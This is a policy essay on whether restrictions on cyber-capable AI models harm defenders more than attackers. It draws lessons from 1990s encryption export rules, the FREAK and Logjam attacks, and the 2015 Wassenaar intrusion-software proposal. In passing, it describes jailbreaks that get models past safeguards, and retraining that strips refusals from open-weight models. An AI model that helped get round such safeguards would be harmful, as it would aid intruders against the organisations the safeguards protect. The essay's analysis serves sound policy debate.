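# Do AI Export Controls and Usage Restrictions Weaken Cyber Defenders More Than Attackers?

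## What is restricted, and why defenders and attackers need the same tools

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take skilled people days or weeks, but AI models now do much of this work on their own. These models are *dual-use*, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A hospital can use one to check its own systems, and a criminal gang can use the same model to break into them.

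Governments and AI developers restrict who may use the most capable of these models, and for what. Governments do it mainly through *export controls*, legal rules that require official permission, called a *licence*, before an item, software or technology goes to foreign places or people. Developers do it through *usage restrictions*, their own limits on what a model will do or for whom. Critics say both kinds of limit hold back law-abiding defenders while attackers find substitutes. Supporters say they buy time to repair software before attackers catch up. The dispute is older than these models. The United States restricted the export of encryption in the 1990s, and in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists.

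### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a file-transfer program used by several thousand organisations mishandles certain file names, so that a stranger can upload a file and make the server execute it. The orderly way to fix such a flaw is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which finders, software makers and others share what they know so that a remedy exists when the public learns of the problem. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The phases do not always occur in that order, and some repeat. For instance, CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may have to validate it again.

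Defenders and attackers find software vulnerabilities in the same ways, such as by reading a program's code or feeding the program malformed input until it misbehaves. They may also give an AI model the same prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a responsible repair or to a break-in.

The next step is to find out whether the flaw can be exploited. A crash on a strange file name may be a harmless bug or a way into the server, and the surest way to tell is to build an exploit and run it against a test copy. The researcher needs a working exploit to convince the vendor that makes the software. The vendor's analyst needs it to check the report and rank it against the others waiting. The attacker needs it to break in. Defenders who test their own organisation by imitating an attacker, known as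 penetration testing or red teaming, need it too. OpenAI acknowledges that people in such work may have to go beyond analysis and confirm, in a controlled environment, that a flaw is exploitable.

The attacker now picks an organisation that runs the program and uses the exploit, which completes the technical work of getting in. The defender still has to get the flaw fixed. The researcher reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary. The vendor confirms it, writes and tests a correction (a *patch*) or a workaround, and publishes an advisory. Each of the several thousand organisations then has to decide how urgent the patch is and install it, which neither the researcher nor the vendor can do for them. In CERT/CC's table of roles, only the deployer, the organisation running the software, has a task in this final phase.

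Publishing an advisory in the meantime shows defenders what to fix and attackers where to look. An attacker can also compare the old version of the program with the patched one to locate the flaw. CERT/CC warns that knowledge of vulnerabilities can increase the attacker's advantage when the organisations that run the software cannot remedy them.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that defenders have to secure everything they own, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Withers argues that AI could widen this gap because the strongest models are expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford them across all its systems while an attacker can still afford to aim one at a chosen target. Attackers also mind less if an automated tool fails or does collateral damage. But Withers judges that, up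 to 2025, AI had helped defenders on balance by letting them scale up routine work and respond in real time, and that the net advantage is not fixed in advance. The file-transfer example supports this view, because an attacker has to break into each organisation separately, whereas one patch closes the hole for every organisation that installs it.

Restrictions on AI models mostly affect finding vulnerabilities and proving they can be exploited, which attackers and defenders both need to do. An attacker who loses access to a good model loses help with nearly every step before the break-in. A defender loses help with the first steps of a longer process, but the later steps depend on them. Defenders also lose some help with writing patches. Because no model can make several thousand organisations install a patch, a head start for defenders can be worth having even if everyone eventually gets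 the same tool.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, apart from listed exclusions. Most of these items need no licence. A licence is required only when another part of the regulations says so, usually because of the item itself, its destination, its recipient or its intended use.

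The *Commerce Control List* sets out sensitive items in numbered categories. An exporter whose item is on the list checks whether its destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter checks for a *licence exception*, a standing permission to export without applying for a licence if stated conditions are met. One such exception, ENC, covers encryption products.

Exporting includes sending software abroad over the internet and releasing controlled technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats such a release, usually called a *deemed export*, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a colleague from Brazil, the law treats the code as exported to Brazil. A security team with members of different nationalities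 can therefore need licences for a conversation in its own office.

Commerce can also act without the list by sending an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice telling one company that a given transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, naming particular customers, often before issuing public rules. Commerce can act quickly this way because nobody outside the government has to see a draft, but that also means outsiders can't point out in advance whom a letter will hurt.

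Controls on advanced AI models are now more likely to come by letter, because the list no longer has a specific entry for them. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created one for *model weights*, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, which it never enforced, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A rule that also tightened controls on advanced chips formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

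Between those dates, on 12 June 2026, Commerce sent a letter telling Anthropic, an American AI developer, that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to them. Lawyers disagree about whether this was an export control in the ordinary sense. A person who types a question into a model on Anthropic's servers receives an answer but never sees the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The probable counter-argument is that foreign laboratories can collect enough answers to train a similar model. If Commerce is right, export controls can cover every conversation with a model, rather than little more than the model's files.

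### Developers' own restrictions

Usage restrictions come in layers, and OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses all the common ones. Its *terms of use* and usage policies forbid, among other things, stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation. Criminals will agree to such terms and then break them.

The other layers act on the request. Developers train models to respond to harmful tasks with a *refusal*; OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example of such a task. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Neither safeguard can identify who is making a request or why. The developer sets the classifier's threshold, and a stricter one blocks more honest requests along with the dishonest ones. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that developers and security professionals might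 be affected while it adjusted its system. An attacker can use a *jailbreak*, a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards, but a law-abiding user will seldom try one.

Under *vetted access*, the developer checks who its users are and gives those who pass more capable or less filtered models than the public gets. OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026 and later divided the work by risk. Its GPT-5.5 model with ordinary vetted access was meant to cover code review, sorting and ranking of reported flaws, malware analysis and patch testing. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for penetration testers and others whose authorised work still ran into refusals. OpenAI therefore drew the line where the researcher in the file-transfer example stops examining the flaw and starts exploiting it. That is sensible if exploits are what attackers lack, but it hinders defenders who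 cannot get a flaw taken seriously without a demonstration.

Vetting sorts people imperfectly. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the scheme under its newer name, asks for identification and details of professional use, and says the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. An impostor or someone with a customer's stolen password gets the same model as the customer, while an honest volunteer with no employer or track record may get no access.

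### Why a published model escapes both

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Publication takes the model out of the export rules, because under Part 734 BIS does not regulate software or technology that is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. Even the January 2025 entry left out the weights of any "published" model, however powerful, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). BIS could reverse this exclusion. It already controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to run on a machine that makes firearm parts. But a new rule could bind only those who post the files in future, and it would not recall copies already on computers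 abroad.

The developer's own restrictions also largely stop working once a model's weights are public. A classifier on the developer's servers cannot screen a copy running on someone else's machine, and further training can remove the refusals. The developer has no account to close and no applicant to vet, and although a licence agreement may still forbid criminal use, nobody monitors compliance. Defenders are equally free of these controls and can run an open-weight model on confidential code without asking permission. In February 2026 OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to supply defenders early.

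### Three claims and four questions

People who object to a restriction often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the restriction harms defenders. This is easy to show, because some defender has usually had a legitimate request refused or a project delayed, but it does little to settle whether the restriction is justified. The second claim is that the restriction harms defenders more than attackers. This also requires evidence about attackers, which is harder to get because they do not publish complaints when a model refuses their requests. The third claim, that the restriction leaves security worse overall, depends on which attacks happen or are prevented as a result.

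Each of these claims can be true without the others. If a developer stopped its model from writing exploits for anyone for a month, penetration testers would lose a month of help. If criminal gangs had nothing comparable, they would lose as much or more, so the defenders' complaint would be accurate but wouldn't show that they lost more than attackers. If the gangs had an open-weight model almost as good, defenders would lose more. Even then, overall security might not suffer. Vendors may already have more reports than they can patch, in which case further discoveries would have sat in a queue, and a small loss to attackers could matter more than a large loss to defenders. Attackers who already hold a stock of working exploits may also lose a great deal of model access and still do just as much damage.

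Supporters argue that restrictions give defenders time. This is also a claim about overall security, and it depends on someone using that time to fix vulnerabilities. A restriction that takes the model from the people making the fixes, as well as from attackers, provides the time but removes one of the best tools for making those fixes.

Four questions help to tell these situations apart, for an encryption rule of the 1990s as much as for a classifier of 2026:

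- Who lost access, and for how long? The wording of a rule can mislead here. The June 2026 letter was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing the two models from all users, Americans included.
- What could attackers use instead? The substitute may be an open-weight model, a jailbreak, a stolen account or a skilled person. It does not have to match the restricted model, only to be good enough to find and exploit one unrepaired flaw.
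- What could defenders use instead? On paper they have the same substitutes. In practice a bank's security team cannot use a stolen account, and its contracts or its own policies may rule out an unfamiliar model too.
- What exemption followed? Restrictions often acquire a *carve-out*, an exemption for a named activity or group, once the complaints arrive. By 30 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Defenders outside such a group go on bearing the cost, and those inside it have already borne it for however long the exemption took to arrive.

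## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret string of zeros and ones, can read it. It protects bank transfers and company files from eavesdroppers, but it also hides the messages of spies and criminals from the agencies that monitor them. The United States therefore kept encryption on the US Munitions List, and companies needed the State Department's permission to sell listed products abroad. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that these controls "primarily delayed defenders" and that limits on AI models could do the same.

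The government aimed the export controls at people who used encryption to hide. The controls did not hinder thieves who broke weak encryption to read other people's data, because those thieves did not need strong encryption themselves. The controls also gave them easier targets.

### What a 40-bit key means

Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own licence. Officials then relaxed the rules piece by piece. In 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, that companies could export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if the programs' keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) sets out the other conditions, including a 512-bit limit for programs that used public-key methods to let two computers agree on a key. (Public-key methods need much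 longer keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key.) The report's committee, drawn from law, intelligence and computer science, could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

An attacker with no shortcut has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so searching them all takes 2<sup>88</sup> times as long. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how long a search would take on average with the technology of late 1995. The table gives their results for three budgets. The last column extends their 56-bit figures by doubling the time for each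 extra bit.

| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 card with a programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> years |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> years |
| $300 million of custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> years |

Even the richest of these attackers would need more than 100,000 times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the controls, had supported the meeting that led to their paper, but experiments confirmed how weak 40-bit keys were. In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order form sent through Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations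 and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer, also in eight days. Strong encryption took hardly more computing than weak encryption, so users gained nothing from the shorter key.

### Weaker products at home

The rules did not limit the encryption that companies could sell inside the United States, but Americans got weaker products anyway. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption and offered a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download than the boxed version because it was much more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the council's committee expected that many would not. Writing a second version cost vendors little, but marketing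 and supporting one cost much more.

The committee concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. The FBI similarly told the committee that the controls may have slowed the spread of encryption products there.

The export rules made it harder for American companies to protect their offices abroad. Intruders broke into a multinational's customer-support offices in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site. The government had exemptions for similar cases and usually granted licences for strong encryption to US-controlled firms and banks, but the process could be slow. One American company applied to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected a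 quick approval, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

### Foreign substitutes

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Their main evidence was a running survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. The council's committee doubted that this count was conclusive. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures, and some of the foreign brochures described poor security. One British product accepted a one-character key. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had found no general-purpose software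 with encryption from any non-American maker. A foreign customer could therefore buy a separate encryption program, but not an equivalent of the American office software with encryption built in.

Stronger evidence came three years later in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which updated the same survey and counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, and the researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The totals also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched, and they do not measure how many people used each product.

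The German company Brokat is better evidence because it shows customers switching. It sold banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers offered, and by 1998 it had half the European internet-banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed a weak browser's traffic through 128-bit encryption. A bank with a budget and a security department could therefore make up for the American restriction, but an ordinary person who downloaded a browser probably didn't know its encryption was weak.

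### What the intelligence and police agencies wanted

According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that police forces also expected to lose sources because of commercial encryption.

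The committee judged that the controls had delayed the spread of encryption. American companies supplied much of the world's software, few foreign rivals offered products with encryption built in, and much of the traffic that agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. But it also noted that people used little encryption inside the United States, where it was legal, so some of the delay probably came from lack of interest. The controls could not stop major powers from encrypting their traffic, because those countries designed their own ciphers. The agencies probably kept access for some years to targets who used whatever came with their software, but gained little against the most capable targets.

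This kind of control works by making a technology less convenient to get. In 1993 federal investigators began examining Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free email-encryption program PGP, after someone else posted it on the internet. They closed the case in 1996 without charges. The committee explained the government's interest by saying that two copies abroad would do no harm but 20 million might. The State Department also allowed exports of a book of printed encryption code, but not of a floppy disk with the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. The government reasoned that typing it in was an extra step at which an adversary might make mistakes. Supporters of limits on AI models make a similar argument today, that a barrier can be useful even if determined people get past it. In the 1990s, most honest users were among the people least likely to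 take the extra step.

### Loosening, 1996 to 2000

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, updated in January 2001, describes how the Clinton administration relaxed the rules. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the maker promised to add key recovery within two years. Key recovery lets a third party unlock the data, and the administration wanted it so that police could still read messages. Companies and privacy groups objected, and in 1998 the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed stronger encryption for insurers, health organisations and online merchants. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers, except in seven countries listed as supporting terrorism.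 It also ended the licence requirement for foreign nationals working on encryption for American firms. It issued the regulations in January 2000.

Several pressures favoured loosening the controls. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign firms such as Brokat. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech. A bill discussed at a 1999 U.S. Senate hearing would have allowed exports of strong American encryption products whenever foreign products matched them. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told reporters that the defence establishment strongly supported the new policy and had written the first draft, the journalist Rachel Chalmers reported at the time.

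Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that industry saw the January 2000 rules as a victory. The government had given up most of its power to delay strong encryption. But according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it still reviewed products before sale and required reports after export, as well as licences for sales to foreign governments and armed forces. The reviews and reports let it see what companies were selling.

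### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees with the server on which cipher to use. The designers of SSL, the protocol for this step, included weak "export-grade" options to comply with the export rules. These options remained in its successor, TLS, and in much web software after the rules ended. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why experts thought they were harmless. Experts expected modern programs to choose a strong cipher, believed that almost no servers offered the weak ones, and thought breaking a new 512-bit key for every connection was too much trouble.

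Each of these assumptions failed in 2015. In March, researchers announced FREAK, an attack on browsers with bugs that let them accept an export-grade key. Someone able to intercept the traffic could force the connection onto the weak key, break it, and then read or alter the traffic. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's website for about $100. Scans reported on Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys, as did 26.3% of all servers offering secure connections and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. Vulnerable browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome.

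The second attack, Logjam, became public that May. It relied on a flaw in TLS itself, so it affected all modern browsers. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) forced connections to use 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key. The method starts from public numbers, and many servers used the same ones. After a week of computing on one common set, the team could break a connection in about a minute. About 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Because 82% of vulnerable servers shared a single set, that one computation was enough to break connections to roughly 7% of the million.

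These figures measure exposure but do not show that anyone stole data this way. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK more useful to state intelligence services than to ordinary criminals, because the attacker has to intercept traffic between the user and the website. Server operators also had fifteen years to disable the old options. Still, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) argues that the export rules had weakened the protocol's design so much that they harmed people using modern encryption. Some of the people exposed in 2015 had never used an exported product, and the rules had never been meant to restrict them.

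### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton administration, compares the June 2026 directive with these rules in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. But the encryption rules weakened the protective product itself, so anyone using a 40-bit browser had worse protection every time they sent a password. A model that looks for vulnerabilities is a tool for testing and repairing other software. Withdrawing it leaves a bank's systems no weaker than before, although flaws the model would have found may stay open. It also takes a tool away from attackers, whereas the encryption rules took nothing from eavesdroppers. The 1990s are therefore probably too one-sided a guide to how restrictions on AI affect defenders and attackers.

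Restrictions are also easier to enforce on hosted AI models than they were on encryption software. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that someone who took one copy of an encryption program abroad could make any number of others, and that a person could memorize the algorithm and carry it across a border. Nobody could recall PGP once it was on the internet. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can record requests, close accounts or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An open-weight model is much closer to PGP, since nobody can recall its copies either.

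## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and the 2015 US proposal

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control some of the tools used to break into computers, so this time attackers could lose something as well as defenders. The United States proposed rules to implement the agreement in 2015 but dropped them after nearly everyone who commented objected, mostly on behalf of defenders.

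### Why the members acted

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, replaced a Cold War committee that Western states had used to keep arms and technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that Wassenaar's members, unlike the old committee's, cannot veto one another's exports. The members meet each December and agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides how strictly to apply them. In 2013 there were 41 members, including the United States, Russia, Turkey and nearly all of the European Union. China, Israel and Brazil were not members.

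The new controls followed the Arab uprisings of 2011. Archives of the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance and censorship technology, and documents from Egypt showed that a British firm had offered the regime a spying program called FinFisher. According to Just Security, FinFisher's maker marketed it to secret police agencies, saying it installed itself through security flaws in how computers update their software. Human-rights groups pressed for export controls, and Britain and France took proposals to Wassenaar (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

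The problem continued after 2011. Documents leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company with a similar product, showed that it had customers in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Russia. A joint filing to the US government, *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), lists these sales as a reason for controls. Collin Anderson, a computer scientist, wrote it with Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and New America's Open Technology Institute.

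### What the 2013 text covers

The agreement defines *intrusion software* by two conditions. First, the software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for keeping hostile code from running, such as confining a program to a closed-off area (sandboxing). Second, it must either extract or change data on the device, or alter "the standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. A note excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that companies install to track their equipment.

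The members did not control intrusion software itself. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, the testimony of the Commerce official then in charge of export controls, gives the reason: anyone with an infected computer could have become an exporter by forwarding an email. They controlled what surrounds it, in three main entries:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
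- 4.D.4 covers software that does any of the same things.
- 4.E.1.c covers technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software.

In the earlier example, a file-transfer program mishandles certain file names. A researcher builds a file that gets past the server's protections and makes it run her code. The file is intrusion software, but she may send it abroad freely. A program specially designed to produce such files, or to send commands to a server the file has compromised, falls under 4.D.4. Her unpublished notes on how to make the file work reliably fall under 4.E.1.c.

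Wassenaar's general notes exempt public-domain software from these entries, along with mass-market software that a buyer can install without much help from the supplier. Wolf gives FinFisher, Hacking Team and the French company Vupen as examples of the sellers that the members had in mind, none of which sold mass-market products. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation, later told Congress that the members meant to control purpose-built suites that act without the owner's knowledge. But the definition does not refer to the owner's knowledge or consent.

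### The proposed rule of 20 May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally implements Wassenaar changes through a final rule. For the 2013 changes, it instead published a draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and asked for comments by 20 July, because officials had begun to suspect that the entries, especially the one on technology, covered much more than they had thought. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It confirmed that the entries covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

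The 2015 proposal would have removed almost every licence exception, though exporters could still have used one for shipments to the US government or on its behalf. BIS proposed to remove the exception for mass-market software, which the Wassenaar text would have allowed, and ENC, the encryption exception. Many security products were exported under ENC because most of them contain some encryption. BIS expected to make up for these losses by granting broad licences for certain kinds of customer.

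Under the draft, officials would look favourably on applications to export to American companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, to business partners in a list of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. They would presume denial for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A *rootkit* is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched. BIS defined neither term. Applicants for products that dealt with intrusion software would have to explain how they had kept rootkit and zero-day exploit functions out, and hand over source code if BIS asked.

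BIS admitted it did not know what the rule would cost. It estimated that the standard application would take 58 minutes to fill in. Symantec, an American maker of security software, said preparing one took it six months on average. The figures measure different things, since a company has to classify its product and gather technical details before it fills in the form, but Symantec's is closer to what a business would notice.

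### The objections, task by task

BIS received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Commenters included the trade body CompTIA, university researchers, rights groups and members of Congress. Google called the rule dangerously broad, and the security companies FireEye and Synack joined a coalition against it. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, BIS tried to calm the dispute by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the answers brought more objections.

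The rule never took effect, so the objectors' figures are forecasts, and most of the objectors would have borne the costs they described. Their examples are still useful because readers can check them against the text of the proposed rule. Several come from a hearing two House subcommittees held on 12 January 2016, published as the House Oversight Committee's *Wassenaar* (2017).

Iain Mulholland of VMware, an American software company, used a flaw in its products to show how many licences a single report could require. A researcher in Poland had found the flaw. The researcher's parent company was in the Netherlands, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. Mulholland counted one licence from Poland to the Netherlands, one from each of those countries to the United States, one from the United States to Canada, and several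 more for foreign colleagues in the American office. He was wrong to include Canada, which the US draft exempted, and he left out India, which it did not exempt. He was still right that a researcher who writes to a vendor's security address cannot know the nationality of whoever is on duty. He expected small research firms to give up, publish their findings or sell them on the black market.

Some evidence went against this prediction. By then 31 members had already put the controls into their own law, and the European Union had them on its list. Yet VMware still received vulnerability reports from Europe, and more than half of the flaws reported to it in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries. Perhaps other governments read the technology entry narrowly, or researchers had not noticed it. Mulholland's own explanation was that the other countries had no security industry large enough to be harmed,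 which fits poorly with his example of a Polish researcher.

**Sharing a proof of concept.** BIS's FAQ said that researchers could send exploit samples abroad without a licence and freely share how to search for a vulnerability, what caused it and how to test it. They would need a licence to share the information required to make an exploit "reliably and predictably" defeat a computer's protections. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that vendors most need this information. Modern operating systems already prevent many flaws from being exploited, and vendors give those flaws low priority. Bratus (2015) argued in his comment to BIS that a report gets higher priority when it shows that the flaw can still be exploited despite the protections. He also pointed out that a typical harmless demonstration, which makes a Windows program open the calculator, meets the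 definition of intrusion software, so a tool that produces such demonstrations would need a licence.

Published information needed no licence, but this exemption worked against coordinated disclosure. A researcher could avoid the paperwork by publishing a flaw before the vendor had a patch, which would also inform attackers. BIS proposed to require a licence for the safer route, private reporting. Bratus noted that universities also depend on unpublished work. His group could examine devices for electricity networks only by signing confidentiality agreements, and many of his graduate students were foreigners, so explaining an exploit to them on campus would have been a deemed export.

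Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft described security staff at one company, based in the United States, Australia and Japan, who want to build a tool to test a product before it goes on sale. Under the 2015 proposal, they would have had to wait for licences before working on it together. Cheri McGuire of Symantec said that her company would need a licence before discussing much of its research with an American citizen working in one of its foreign offices. Symantec held fewer than a dozen licences and estimated that it would need at least 1,000. BIS said it expected to issue one broad licence for each company, which could have cut that number, and it promised favourable treatment for subsidiaries. But companies could not plan around such licences until BIS issued them.

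The draft clearly covered penetration testing. Banks, hospitals and energy companies with foreign branches would have needed licences to attack their own networks for practice. Testers often write small programs during a job to see how far an intruder could get, and they would have needed permission to take the tools for this work abroad. Goodwin gave the example of a German infrastructure company that calls in an American firm because it suspects an intruder is still on its network. The investigators need tools that the intruder will not detect, and avoiding detection is one of the features in the definition of intrusion software.

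The presumption of denial would have made matters worse because, on a strict reading, BIS would have refused licences for standard security testing tools. Users load exploits into commercial testing platforms such as CANVAS and Core Impact, and researchers often release an exploit for a new flaw as a module for such a platform. A platform that accepts modules can therefore run a zero-day exploit, whatever its maker intends.

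Symantec and FireEye argued that their endpoint security products, which run on each of an organisation's computers and watch for attacks, could count as intrusion software because of how they monitor programs. To see what a program is doing, these products often "hook" it, inserting their own instructions where the program would normally call the operating system. This changes the program's execution path so that outside instructions run. If the products counted as intrusion software, the central console that installs and updates them on thousands of machines would need a licence, because it delivers and communicates with them.

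It is less clear whether endpoint products met the first half of the definition. They would also have to defeat protective countermeasures or avoid detection, and makers of security software would probably disagree about how often their products do this. BIS said it knew of no defensive products besides penetration-testing tools that the rule would catch, but Bratus gave several examples. A malware sandbox runs captured malware in isolation and exchanges messages with it, so it is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Cisco had released a tool that defeated a piece of ransomware, extracted the key and let victims recover their files, and Bratus argued that this tool met every part of the definition. Courses that teach students to break into deliberately weak programs also had to generate and deliver exploits.

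### The argument from the definition

These objections share the premise that the definition identifies software by what it does to a computer, and that a hired tester's software does the same things as an intruder's. Just Security pointed out when the text was new that a line of code that installs a tester's rootkit looks much like one that installs FinFisher. Critics concluded that no wording based on technical function could separate the two, and that licences would slow down only legitimate users. McGuire told the House hearing that the rule would "handcuff security vendors" while imposing no restrictions on criminals.

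The premise is sound, and the American government largely accepted it. The conclusion about attackers is weaker, because the Wassenaar members wrote the controls for companies like Hacking Team and Gamma, the firm behind FinFisher, and not for criminals, who would never apply for a licence. These companies have offices and contracts, and they can lose a sale if a government refuses permission. A licensing rule can reach them even if its definition also covers many others.

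Narrower controls might not stop sales to repressive governments. Goodwin told the hearing that Italy had given Hacking Team a licence while the controls were in force, and that leaked emails then showed the company had sold its software to Ethiopia and Sudan. Narrower wording would not have prevented this, because Hacking Team was one of the companies it was meant to cover. The failure lay with the government that approved the licence. Other panel members asked why a repressive government would not simply buy from a country outside Wassenaar or from the black market. Ganzer called that a difficult question, and could answer only that Wassenaar members make a good share of the market's advanced products. Mulholland thought the controls would only make such governments pay more. He meant this as a criticism, but a supporter could fairly count the higher price as part of the benefit.

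### The case for controls

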